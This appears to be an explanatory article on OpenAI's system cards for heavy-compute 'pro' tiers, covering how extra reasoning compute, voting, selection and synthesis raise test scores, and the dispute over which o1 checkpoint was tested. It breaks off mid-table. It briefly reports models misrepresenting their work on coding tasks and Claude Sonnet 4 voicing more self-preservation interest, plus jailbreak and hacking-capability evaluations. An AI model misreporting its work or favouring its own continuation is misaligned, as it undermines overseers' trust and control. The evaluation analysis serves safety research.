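# Safety documentation for OpenAI's o1-pro, o3-pro and later heavy-compute tiers

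## What system cards and "pro" tiers are

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report its safety tests, risk ratings and safeguards. OpenAI publishes one with most of its major releases. Outside researchers, journalists and officials read the cards closely because most of the testing happens inside the company before the public can use the model. Businesses also read them when deciding whether a model suits sensitive work.

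Since late 2024 OpenAI has also sold "pro" tiers. A pro tier runs an ordinary release (the base model) with more computing power per answer, at a higher price. OpenAI has published separate safety results for some of these tiers but not others. For example, it released o3-pro without its own card. OpenAI's stated reason was that o3-pro uses the same underlying model as o3. The strength of that reason depends on what a card measures and what the extra computing power does.

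### Behaviour and capability

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is a typical example, and much of it covers how the model tends to behave in use. In one test, OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) into requests for forbidden content, and an automated grader checked the replies. On prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning model of the GPT-5 family, avoided unsafe output 99.5% of the time, compared with 98.5% for its predecessor o3. In another test, OpenAI gave the models coding tasks with an obstacle they could not remove. gpt-5-thinking misrepresented what it had done 17% of the time, and o3 did so 47% of the time. Later documents include similar results. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra, a September 2026 model, handles harmful requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

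Dangerous-capability tests measure how much the model could help someone do serious damage if it cooperated fully. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because refusals, which count as successes in jailbreak tests, would interfere with measuring what the model can do. OpenAI then uses the results to rate the model's capability. It decided to treat gpt-5-thinking as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and described this as a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

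The distinction between refusals and capability matters more than usual for pro tiers. Refusals plausibly carry over from a base model to its pro tier, because the same training produced both. OpenAI also holds that reasoning helps its models follow safety policies and resist attempts to bypass them. If so, more reasoning should not weaken refusals. The same argument does not apply to capability, because people pay for a pro tier to solve problems that the base model gets wrong, and there is no obvious reason why the improvement would exclude problems in virology or network intrusion.

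### Reasoning models and inference compute

All the pro tiers run on reasoning models, which generate a long stretch of intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI trains them to do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Over many rounds, the models get better at trying different strategies and correcting their own mistakes. Developers measure the chain of thought in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to OpenAI's developer guide to reasoning models, a problem can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which customers pay for but cannot read.

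Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computing power used while a model answers, rather than while it trains. A developer can increase it by letting the model reason for longer. OpenAI's setting for this is called reasoning effort, and on its current models it ranges from "none" or "low" up to "max", depending on the model.

The other way to use more computation is parallel test-time compute, in which the system runs several lines of reasoning on the same question, then selects one result or combines them. It might take a majority vote, or have a model grade the candidates and return the best. Neither method changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Both can still raise a test score, if only because several attempts are more likely than one to include a success.

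### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI decides what to test for, and how to respond to the results, under its Preparedness Framework. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025 and covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three areas of capability and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented routes.

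| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new attack strategies from a high-level goal |
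| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. At Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Critical was a distant prospect in 2025, but OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. Astra was the first of its models to reach that level in any area. Constantin (2026) had reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was already rewriting the policy.

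Nobody can directly observe whether a model has reached one of these capability levels, so OpenAI relies on automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores set in advance that it treats as a sign that a level may be near. The results go to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which can accept them or ask for deeper work such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful abilities) or laboratory studies. The committee then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

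Two commitments in the policy are relevant to pro tiers. OpenAI intends its tests to approximate everything an adversary could extract from the model, and it lists using the "highest-capability tier of system settings" as one way to do this. It also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better prompting and tooling may come later. The first commitment seems to favour testing at pro settings when a pro tier is on sale, but it applies only from April 2025, about four weeks after o1-pro reached outside developers and eight weeks before o3-pro appeared.

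### The tiers so far

The first pro tier was "o1 pro mode", which OpenAI offered through a $200-a-month ChatGPT plan. The newsletter article *Higher Reasoning* described it as o1 with more processing at inference. OpenAI later also sold the tiers through its API, which other companies use to build on its models. The dates and pro prices below come mainly from OpenAI's developer pages *o1-pro*, *o3-pro*, *GPT-5 pro*, *GPT-5.2 Pro*, *GPT-5.4 Pro* and *GPT-5.5 Pro*. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, with input before output where both are given.

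| Pro tier | Release | Pro price | Base price | Ratio | System card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-pro | 19 March 2025 (API) | 150 / 600 | 15 (input) | 10 | None of its own |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 20 / 80 | 2 / 8 | 10 | None of its own |
| GPT-5 pro | 7 August 2025 (ChatGPT), 6 October 2025 (API) | 15 / 120 | 1.25 / 10 | 12 | GPT-5 card, largely through the base model's results |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 21 / 168 | 1.75 / 14 | 12 | Outside researchers found no results for the pro tier |
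| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 30 / 180 | 2.50 (input) | 12 | A card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, not for Pro |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 24 April 2026 (API) | 30 / 180 | 5 (input) | 6 | GPT-5.5 card, with some separate tests |
| Pro mode on GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | Base rate, more tokens | Varies by model | 1 | No separate tier; any coverage is in the model's card |
| Pro mode on GPT-6 | September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | Base rate, more tokens | 10 / 50 (Astra) | 1 | No separate tier; any coverage is in the model's card |

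VentureBeat's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is here* gives the base price of GPT-5.2, and its *OpenAI launches o3-pro AI model* gives the base price of o3. ChatGPT also had a GPT-5.1 Pro until 11 March 2026, according to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* by Intertwinesys, a site that tracks OpenAI's announcements.

The price ratio is not a reliable measure of how much additional computing each answer gets. A customer pays 20 cents for 20,000 output tokens on GPT-5 and $2.40 for the same number on GPT-5 pro, but OpenAI has not said that the computing behind those tokens also differs twelvefold. Prices also change for commercial reasons. At launch, o3-pro cost only a third more per input token than the ordinary o1.

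The last two rows reflect a change in the product. Up to GPT-5.5, pro was a separate model with its own name and prices. Since the 9 July 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*, it has been a mode that developers switch on for an existing model. OpenAI charges the standard rate for all the tokens that go into the final answer, so customers can now get some idea from the bill of how much more work the system did. Developers set reasoning effort separately, so pro mode can run at medium effort and standard mode at the maximum. OpenAI offers the mode on "GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models". It is unclear whether that includes the newest pair, which OpenAI announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

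### What OpenAI has disclosed about how they work

OpenAI has disclosed little about how the pro tiers work. The most specific description is in the GPT-5 card, where OpenAI defines gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking "using a setting that makes use of parallel test time compute". It used the same term for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. The GPT-5 definition establishes that the base model and the pro tier share their weights and that the pro tier runs more than one line of reasoning. It leaves out how many lines there are and how the system arrives at one answer from several results, both of which would matter for estimating how the setting affects test results.

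The developer pages for o1-pro and o3-pro contain nothing as specific. OpenAI writes there that o1-pro "uses more compute to think harder and provide consistently better answers", and repeats the sentence for o3-pro with only the name changed. That description would fit either one long chain of thought or a dozen short ones. The nearest thing to further evidence is a table in the GPT-5 card that lists o3 Pro as the predecessor of gpt-5-thinking-pro. The table shows which product replaces which, not how either one works, though the two may well have worked alike.

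OpenAI has said more about what the additional computing does, and its main claim is that it makes the model more consistent. When it launched o3-pro, it used a "4/4 reliability" test, which counts a question as solved only if the model answers it correctly in all four attempts. InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches o3-pro Model Focused on Reliability, Amid Mixed User Feedback* reports that o3-pro beat both o3 and o1-pro on this test.

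OpenAI's recent wording is vaguer again. In *Using GPT-5.6*, OpenAI says pro mode applies "more model work" before returning a single final answer, and tells developers they don't need to ask for several candidate answers themselves. This is compatible with parallel reasoning, but OpenAI doesn't say that pro mode uses it.

### The weights or the system

If a pro tier and its base model have identical weights, one view is that testing the base model is enough. Both products have learned the same things about pathogens and software flaws, and both have had the same safety training. Repeating every test for each new setting would also take time and money, perhaps without revealing anything new. OpenAI took this view of most of the GPT-5 safety tests. It called the gpt-5-thinking results "strong proxies" for the pro setting and chose not to rerun those tests.

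The other view starts from what a customer, or an attacker with a customer's account, can use. People outside the company use the weights only in combination with a compute budget, a method of choosing among answers and a set of tools. The tools differ between tiers in ways unrelated to training. Through the API, GPT-5.5 Pro can run code in an interpreter and commands in a hosted shell, while GPT-5.4 Pro can do neither but can operate a computer's interface. An evaluator interested in hacking would want to know which of these tools the tested system had.

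OpenAI's policy is unclear on whether giving a model much more compute per answer calls for a new evaluation. It defines most thresholds by what "the model" can do, but it requires safeguards for "covered systems", and the Critical threshold for cybersecurity begins with "a tool-augmented model". OpenAI must evaluate every new frontier model. It must also run new evaluations when a significant change in deployment conditions means the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. Its examples of such changes are fine-tuning, releasing weights and significant new features, but not a large increase in compute per answer. The policy also covers incremental updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", which is somewhat circular because finding such an increase requires testing. The Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases.

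So under the policy, OpenAI can treat a pro tier as the same model at a different setting, or as a new system that needs its own evidence. Which treatment is right depends largely on whether the additional compute can change a dangerous-capability result enough to alter the rating or the safeguards that follow from it.

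## How extra reasoning compute raises a test score

In December 2024 OpenAI invited ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, to test a preview of o3 at two levels of compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger run used about 172 times as much compute. At the token price OpenAI later set for o3-pro, it would have cost $4,560 a puzzle, and the smaller run about $27. On average, the score rose by roughly 1.6 percentage points each time compute doubled.

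The preview was not the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, and OpenAI had trained it on part of the benchmark's public training set, so its scores are a poor guide to the released model's performance. Comparing the two runs still shows how much compute alone can change a score. ARC Prize could only speculate about how the system turned 1,024 samples into an answer. The method matters because evaluators can calculate the maximum possible score from the base model's results for only some ways of using extra compute.

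### One longer attempt

The simplest method is to let a single attempt run longer. A reasoning model then has more room to correct its mistakes, and an agent (a model that uses tools in a loop) can also run a command, read the output and try something else. This changes the probability that the attempt succeeds, but no formula gives the size of the change, so evaluators have to measure it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how extra reasoning compute affects scores on hacking tests. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reran parts of their private test suites with much higher token limits than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the limit raised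 the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and newer models gained more than older ones. The average attempt at the 50-million limit cost around $10, which many attackers could afford. AISI's samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to measure the success rates precisely.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from later in 2026, expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which a model has an 80% chance of success. For the best models, the horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The higher figure is probably an extrapolation, since AISI wrote in May 2026 that the longest task in its cyber suite takes 12 hours. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because agents need more tokens for tasks that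 take people longer, so a fixed limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks, requires a 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's performance in AISI's tests also kept rising up to the token limits, which were 50 million per attempt on narrow hacking tasks and 100 million on simulated networks. AISI's scores for the base model are therefore lower bounds, even though these limits far exceed what an ordinary answer uses.

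Offensive and defensive security tasks may respond differently to extra compute. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave agents 39 offensive challenges and a separate set of investigations in which they searched a company's security logs for signs of a break-in. DeepSeek v4 Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, solved 76.1% of the offensive challenges when the researchers counted only successes that cost up to $0.80, and 86.4% with the full budget of $2.10. On the investigations, doubling the budget from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, with about 11% more tool calls. The researchers concluded that choosing searches carefully mattered more in defence than the amount of reasoning.

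Even on the offensive challenges, GPT-5.5 achieved most of its successes under the lower budget, so it had little to gain from the higher one. A flat curve like this can reflect the benchmark's difficulty more than the model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that extra compute has little effect on tasks that are too easy or so hard that the model rarely reaches a correct solution.

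Longer reasoning can also lower a score. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote simple counting questions, all with the answer "2", and inserted irrelevant mathematics or code. With the mathematical distractions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. DeepSeek R1's fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions, while o3's was steadier. The DeepSeek result is weaker evidence than it appears because the researchers sampled five answers to each question and sorted them by length, so confusion may have caused the long reasoning rather than resulted from it. Opus 4's accuracy also fell when they set the reasoning budget themselves. They designed these questions to provoke failure, and found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests.

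Gema and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned for longer, which is a small reason to doubt that behavioural results always carry over to a pro tier.

Results in biology are also mixed. *PhageBench* (2026) tested models on the raw genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. Reasoning before answering raised most models' scores, but it made Gemini 3 Flash worse at predicting which host a virus infects.

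### Repeated attempts

A system can also make several attempts at the same task. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent. All k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a task with probability p = 0.2 on each independent attempt, the probability that ten attempts all fail is 0.8^10, or about 0.11. Its pass@10, the probability that at least one of the ten succeeds, is therefore about 89%.

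*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the pass@k measure to HumanEval, a test of code writing. Evaluators often run more than k attempts and calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success. For example, with one success in 16 attempts, pass@12 is 12/16, or 75%.

The formula holds for one task at a time. Applied to an average over many tasks, it gives too high a figure unless all the tasks are equally hard. For example, if a model has a 40% chance of solving each task in half of a test and no chance on the rest, its average is 20%, but its pass@10 is just under 50% and more attempts can't raise it above that. AISI's results for GPT-5.5 on expert-level hacking tasks are consistent with some variation in difficulty. The model scored 66.7% with one attempt and 90.5% with five, whereas the formula predicts 99.6%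 with five. The margins of error are wide enough that the true gap between the score and the prediction could be small.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly at AISI, ran six models on five benchmarks with the same agent software. They measured how much each score rose between a typical published token limit and a much higher one. They also compared one attempt that could use the full higher limit with ten attempts that each had a tenth of it.

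| Benchmark | Increase in token limit | Gain from the increase (points) | One long attempt | At least one success in ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
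| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Longer attempts barely raised HealthBench scores, even with a limit more than 600 times higher, but repeated attempts raised them a great deal. FrontierMath showed the opposite pattern. For hacking, McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's data on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. All ten models they covered were still improving at 50 million tokens.

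Newer models gained less from splitting a fixed compute budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones, though the researchers used only twelve problems from that benchmark. These results are not direct evidence about pro tiers, which add compute to each answer and do not have to divide a fixed amount.

The last column of the table also counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded, but a pro-tier customer receives only one answer. The customer's benefit depends on how well the system turns many attempts into that answer.

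### Voting

A majority vote returns the answer that most attempts agree on. On a question with two possible answers, a vote of five is correct when three or more attempts are correct, which happens with probability:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The vote is right 68% of the time if each attempt is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each attempt is right 40% of the time. Voting makes the model's most common answer even more likely to be chosen, so it lowers accuracy on questions that the model tends to get wrong. With enough votes, accuracy on each question approaches either 100% or zero.

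*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that a model's average accuracy is therefore not enough to predict the effect of voting. A vote of five adds 8 points for a model that has a 60% chance of being right on every question, but nothing for a model that is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Asking each question twice helps tell these cases apart. Liu proves that three votes must beat one, on average, if pairs with exactly one correct answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none.

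Extra votes have also lowered accuracy in practice. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, which judged coding agents' work against a list of yes-or-no criteria. On the one-fifth of criteria that it usually judged wrongly, its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five. The researchers chose those criteria using the same runs that they counted as votes, which exaggerates the fall. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) had already shown that, as a result, the total score on a test that mixes easy and hard questions can rise with the first few votes and then decline.

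Voting would also produce the kind of consistency that OpenAI advertised for o3-pro with its "4/4 reliability" test. A model that answers a two-way question correctly 80% of the time will get it right four times in a row 41% of the time. Taking the majority answer from five attempts raises its accuracy to 94%, and its chance of four in a row to 79%. OpenAI has not said that o3-pro uses voting, so this is only one possible explanation.

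When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes because wrong answers tend to be scattered. *Aviary* (2024) reports that voting added about 20 points to agents' accuracy on SeqQA and LitQA2, two multiple-choice biology tests. The researchers threw out failed and unsure attempts before counting, which may account for some of the gain. OpenAI uses multiple-choice questions in some of its own biological-risk tests, and a system can vote on those without being able to check its answers in a laboratory. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Pro narrowly passed an expert baseline on one of these tests that GPT-5.5 missed, but the system card doesn't identify voting as the reason.

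### Selecting

A selector examines the attempts and returns the one it rates highest. It can return a correct answer that only one attempt in ten produced, which a vote would normally discard. If it always picks a correct answer when there is one, the system's score equals pass@k.

Much of hacking allows an almost perfect check. A captured string either matches the expected one or doesn't, and an attacker can run an exploit to see whether it works. Programmers can similarly run tests on their code. But the decisive check for a biological protocol is an experiment, which takes time, materials and skill. Without a reliable check, the selector has to judge the answers by reading them, which can be nearly as hard as answering the question.

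A model given many attempts at a problem can produce a correct answer much more often than a selection method can pick it out. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, solved 82.9% of competition mathematics problems at least once in 100 attempts and 98.4% in 10,000. When voting or a separate model trained to score answers chose the final answer, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a hard set of problems. Going from 8 to 16 attempts raised the share of problems with at least one correct attempt (pass@k) from 60.3% to 68.9%, while the accuracy of the answer that a trained method selected stayed at about 38%.

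If a system keeps generating answers until one passes a check, the checker's errors limit how accurate the system can be. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and a checker accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the checker will accept 20 correct answers and 8 wrong ones on average, so the system will be right 20 times in 28, or 71% of the time. Allowing more attempts cannot raise this figure, because the checker's error rate stays the same. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, established the general result and tested it on programming problems with incomplete tests. When they penalized wrong answers that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

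McFadyen and colleagues measured the value of checking answers more directly by letting models submit repeated answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, models that learned whether each submission was correct improved on their first-answer score by 25.2 points, compared with 9.3 points for models without that information. The 9.3-point gain is a generous estimate because the researchers gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct.

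### Synthesis

In synthesis, a model reads several attempts and writes a new answer. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) describes a small system that does this for a physics olympiad problem. The system writes four solutions, in two pairs. The model checks each pair for errors and writes one corrected solution, then does the same with the two corrected solutions. The paper argues that a model can more easily spot which of two conflicting solutions is wrong than judge a single solution alone. It likens the approach to Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, which are also heavy-compute products.

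Because the final answer is new, it can be correct even when every earlier attempt was wrong. One attempt may set up a calculation correctly but make an arithmetic error, while another gets the arithmetic right but the setup wrong. pass@k counts both as failures, but a model that reads both may be able to combine the correct parts.

In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to combine eight solutions to competition mathematics problems. In one of twelve comparisons, on a set of 30 problems, synthesis slightly beat pass@8, the rate at which at least one of the eight solutions is correct. The combined answer was correct 17.0% of the time, and pass@8 was 16.1%. In the other eleven comparisons, synthesis did better than voting but stayed below pass@8. The eight solutions came from a model with its reasoning mode switched off, so some of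 the gain over pass@8 may have come from fresh reasoning by the model that combined them.

Repeated rounds can produce much larger gains over a single attempt. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) started with 16 solutions to each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the benchmark on which ARC Prize tested o3. In each round, they drew 16 random groups of four solutions and had the model write an improved solution from each group. After the last round, they picked one solution at random. Ten rounds raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.8% to 59.3% without any outside check on its answers. The model also outperformed Gemini 3 Deep Think at about a tenth of the cost.

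Synthesis can also lose a correct answer found in one of the attempts. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) examined 19 questions from Humanity's Last Exam where one of eight attempts was correct but the combined answer was wrong. In 13 of them, the combining model had the right evidence but misread or ignored it. Synthesis may therefore score above or below pass@k, and only a test of the complete system will show which.

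### What a base-model score can rule out

A vote or a selector can only return an answer that one of the attempts produced, so it can succeed only when at least one attempt did. A base model's pass@12 score is therefore an upper bound, apart from sampling error, for a pro tier that merely picks among twelve or fewer independent attempts of the same kind. In its professional capture-the-flag test for GPT-5.5, OpenAI ran 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12. That result would be a cautious proxy for a tier that picked among twelve attempts, since pass@12 assumes a perfect selector.

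A pass@1 score provides no such bound. A model that solves a task occasionally can solve it reliably if it can make enough attempts and recognise success. Even a score of zero is weak evidence when it comes from a few attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail three times in a row 86% of the time, but will succeed at least once in twelve attempts 46% of the time. OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 on CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications, at pass@1 over three attempts. It wanted to measure consistency, which matters because repeated failures may alert a defender. That is a reasonable purpose, but the score is little help in estimating the most a heavier setting could achieve.

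The pass@12 bound also depends on details that OpenAI has mostly not published. It fails if the pro tier runs more than twelve attempts, if each attempt reasons for longer or has better tools than the tested ones, if the attempts share information as they run, or if the system synthesises an answer from them instead of selecting one. OpenAI's phrase "parallel test time compute" covers both selection and synthesis, so an outside reader cannot tell whether the bound applies.

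With a large enough compute budget, a base model's test result could be more informative about a pro tier than the price difference between them suggests. An attacker who can check results can run the base model many times and keep what works, and an evaluator can do the same. A base model that has spent 50 million tokens on a hacking task may well have used more compute than a pro tier spends on one answer, so its score could be a fair proxy for that answer. It would be a worse proxy for a pro tier working as an agent for hours, with several lines of reasoning at every step. AISI found that GPT-5.5 was still improving when it reached its compute limits, so without a test it is hard to rule out that such an agent would do better.

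## o1-pro and the o1 system card

OpenAI released o1 and o1 pro mode together on 5 December 2024. Until then, customers had used o1-preview and o1-mini, which came out in September. *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT* (Metz, 2024) reported that the company launched the more expensive Pro plan on the same day. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* described pro mode as "a version of o1" with more compute.

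At launch, pro mode showed a modest benchmark gain over o1. According to *Higher Reasoning*, o1 solved 78% of competition mathematics problems and pro mode solved 86%. On the "4/4 reliability" test, which counts a problem as solved only if all four attempts are correct, o1 scored 67% and pro mode 80%. With a 78% chance on every problem, o1 would have scored only 37% on this test. It must therefore have already solved most of the problems reliably, which left pro mode a fairly small set to improve on.

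On 17 December OpenAI brought o1, but not o1-pro, to its API. In *AMA on the 17th of December with OpenAI's API Team*, a developer, danizord (2024), asked how o1-pro differed from o1 with high reasoning effort. OpenAI replied that high effort makes the model think for longer in a single turn, whereas o1-pro uses techniques that go beyond this. Running several attempts in parallel would fit that answer, but OpenAI did not name the techniques.

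o1-pro reached the API on 19 March 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI limited it at first to developers who had spent at least $5 on its API services. According to Neowin's *OpenAI's o1 pro now available to developers*, it supported function calling, which lets a model use outside software, and cost half as much for requests sent in batches. A ChatGPT subscriber had to type in a question and wait. API customers could build o1-pro into an agent or send it thousands of requests automatically.

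OpenAI did not mention safety tests of o1-pro in the launch post, its newsletter *Advanced Voice Mode gets video* (2024), its developer page for the model, or the spokesperson's statement quoted in BGR's *ChatGPT O1-Pro Is OpenAI's Best And Most Expensive Reasoning AI*. It also did not explain why it published no separate card. The phrase "a version of o1" suggests that OpenAI thought the o1 results were enough, but it did not make that argument.

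The current version of the o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024) never mentions o1-pro. Its closest statement is that the evaluations "pertain to the full family of o1 models", which could include pro mode. But the same sentence appears in the September system card for o1-preview and o1-mini (OpenAI, 2024), published almost three months before pro mode went on sale, so it is weak evidence that anyone had pro mode in mind.

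### Which versions of o1 OpenAI tested

Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and the one they test may not be the one they release. In the original card of 5 December, OpenAI (2024) disclosed in a single sentence that the model in its Preparedness tests was "near-final". On 19 December it added a section that named two checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Tests |
|---|---|
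| o1-near-final-checkpoint | Preparedness tests of dangerous capabilities; external red-teaming |
| o1-dec5-release | Refusals, jailbreaks and other safety tests; chain-of-thought safety; multilingual performance |

The behaviour results therefore come from the model that customers received, and the dangerous-capability results from an earlier one. OpenAI said it had since made "incremental post-training improvements" in how well o1 followed instructions and formats. Post-training, the later stage of training, shapes how a model responds. The underlying pre-trained model had not changed, and OpenAI concluded that the earlier results still applied.

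That conclusion is hardest to accept for the hacking tests. With 12 attempts at each challenge, the near-final checkpoint solved 13% of the university-level challenges and 13% of the professional ones, while the older o1-preview solved 25% and 16%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following, which OpenAI then improved in o1 before release. The released model might well have scored higher, but the updated card doesn't report a rerun.

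Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming issues that OpenAI used in its tests of model autonomy, give some idea of how much difference post-training could make. The near-final checkpoint solved 40.9% of the problems. *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers* (2024) reports 48.9% for the version released through the API on 17 December. The two figures are probably comparable, because o1-preview scored 41.3% in both documents. OpenAI had given the 17 December version further post-training, which may account for some of the eight-point difference.

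Some scores rose, but on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, the score fell from 47% for the 5 December release to 42.6% for the 17 December version. OpenAI wrote that the newer version maintained the frontier capabilities evaluated in the card, but a footnote in the updated card excludes that version from the card's scope. OpenAI's developer page for o1-pro does not specify which version of o1 the product runs.

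### Mowshowitz's criticism and OpenAI's replies

The low scores drew attention as soon as the card came out. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, pointed out that o1 was worse than o1-preview in many ways on OpenAI's own benchmarks. An OpenAI employee who posts as "Roon" replied that the company had not run some of the tests on the release version, and that he was not sure why it had not explained this better.

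Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected these exchanges and made the fullest criticism in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. He had drafted a review of the card before he realised that many of the results came from a weaker model. He objected that the card was meant to establish whether o1 was safe to release but mostly reported tests of another model. He also thought OpenAI had failed to draw out what even the weaker checkpoint could do.

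Mowshowitz saw o1 pro as a further problem because he repeatedly could not tell whether a given result in the card covered it. On 11 December he sent OpenAI a draft and asked which parts of the card reflected the full o1 or o1 pro, and how it would handle this in future. He had received no substantive reply by the afternoon of 13 December.

Roon gave a fuller explanation in public, writing that the tested checkpoint followed instructions less well and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way". When asked why OpenAI did not rerun the tests and revise the card, he said rapid progress meant the company had to write more of these cards. He added that the Preparedness tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, not to show off its abilities.

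This last point has some merit, because a precise score is unnecessary when a model falls far short of a danger level. But testing a weaker model cannot show that a stronger one is safe without some estimate of the difference between them, and by Roon's own account the released model was stronger.

The section OpenAI added on 19 December confirmed Mowshowitz's main claim about the dangerous-capability tests but showed that he had guessed wrong about the refusal tests, which OpenAI had run on the released version. He had also wrongly assumed that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had worked with the final o1; the original card specified an earlier checkpoint. The new section did not address his question about o1 pro.

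Mowshowitz thought o1 might deserve a Medium rating in more areas, but he would have been surprised if it deserved a High one. He was more worried that the same mistakes could lead OpenAI to misclassify a later model that was High.

### How close o1 came to the next rating

OpenAI rated o1 under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which was still in force when o1-pro reached the API. The framework had four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical), and OpenAI could deploy a model only if its rating after safeguards was Medium or below. The Safety Advisory Group rated o1 Medium overall.

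| Area | Rating | If it had been one level higher | Result that helps to show the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
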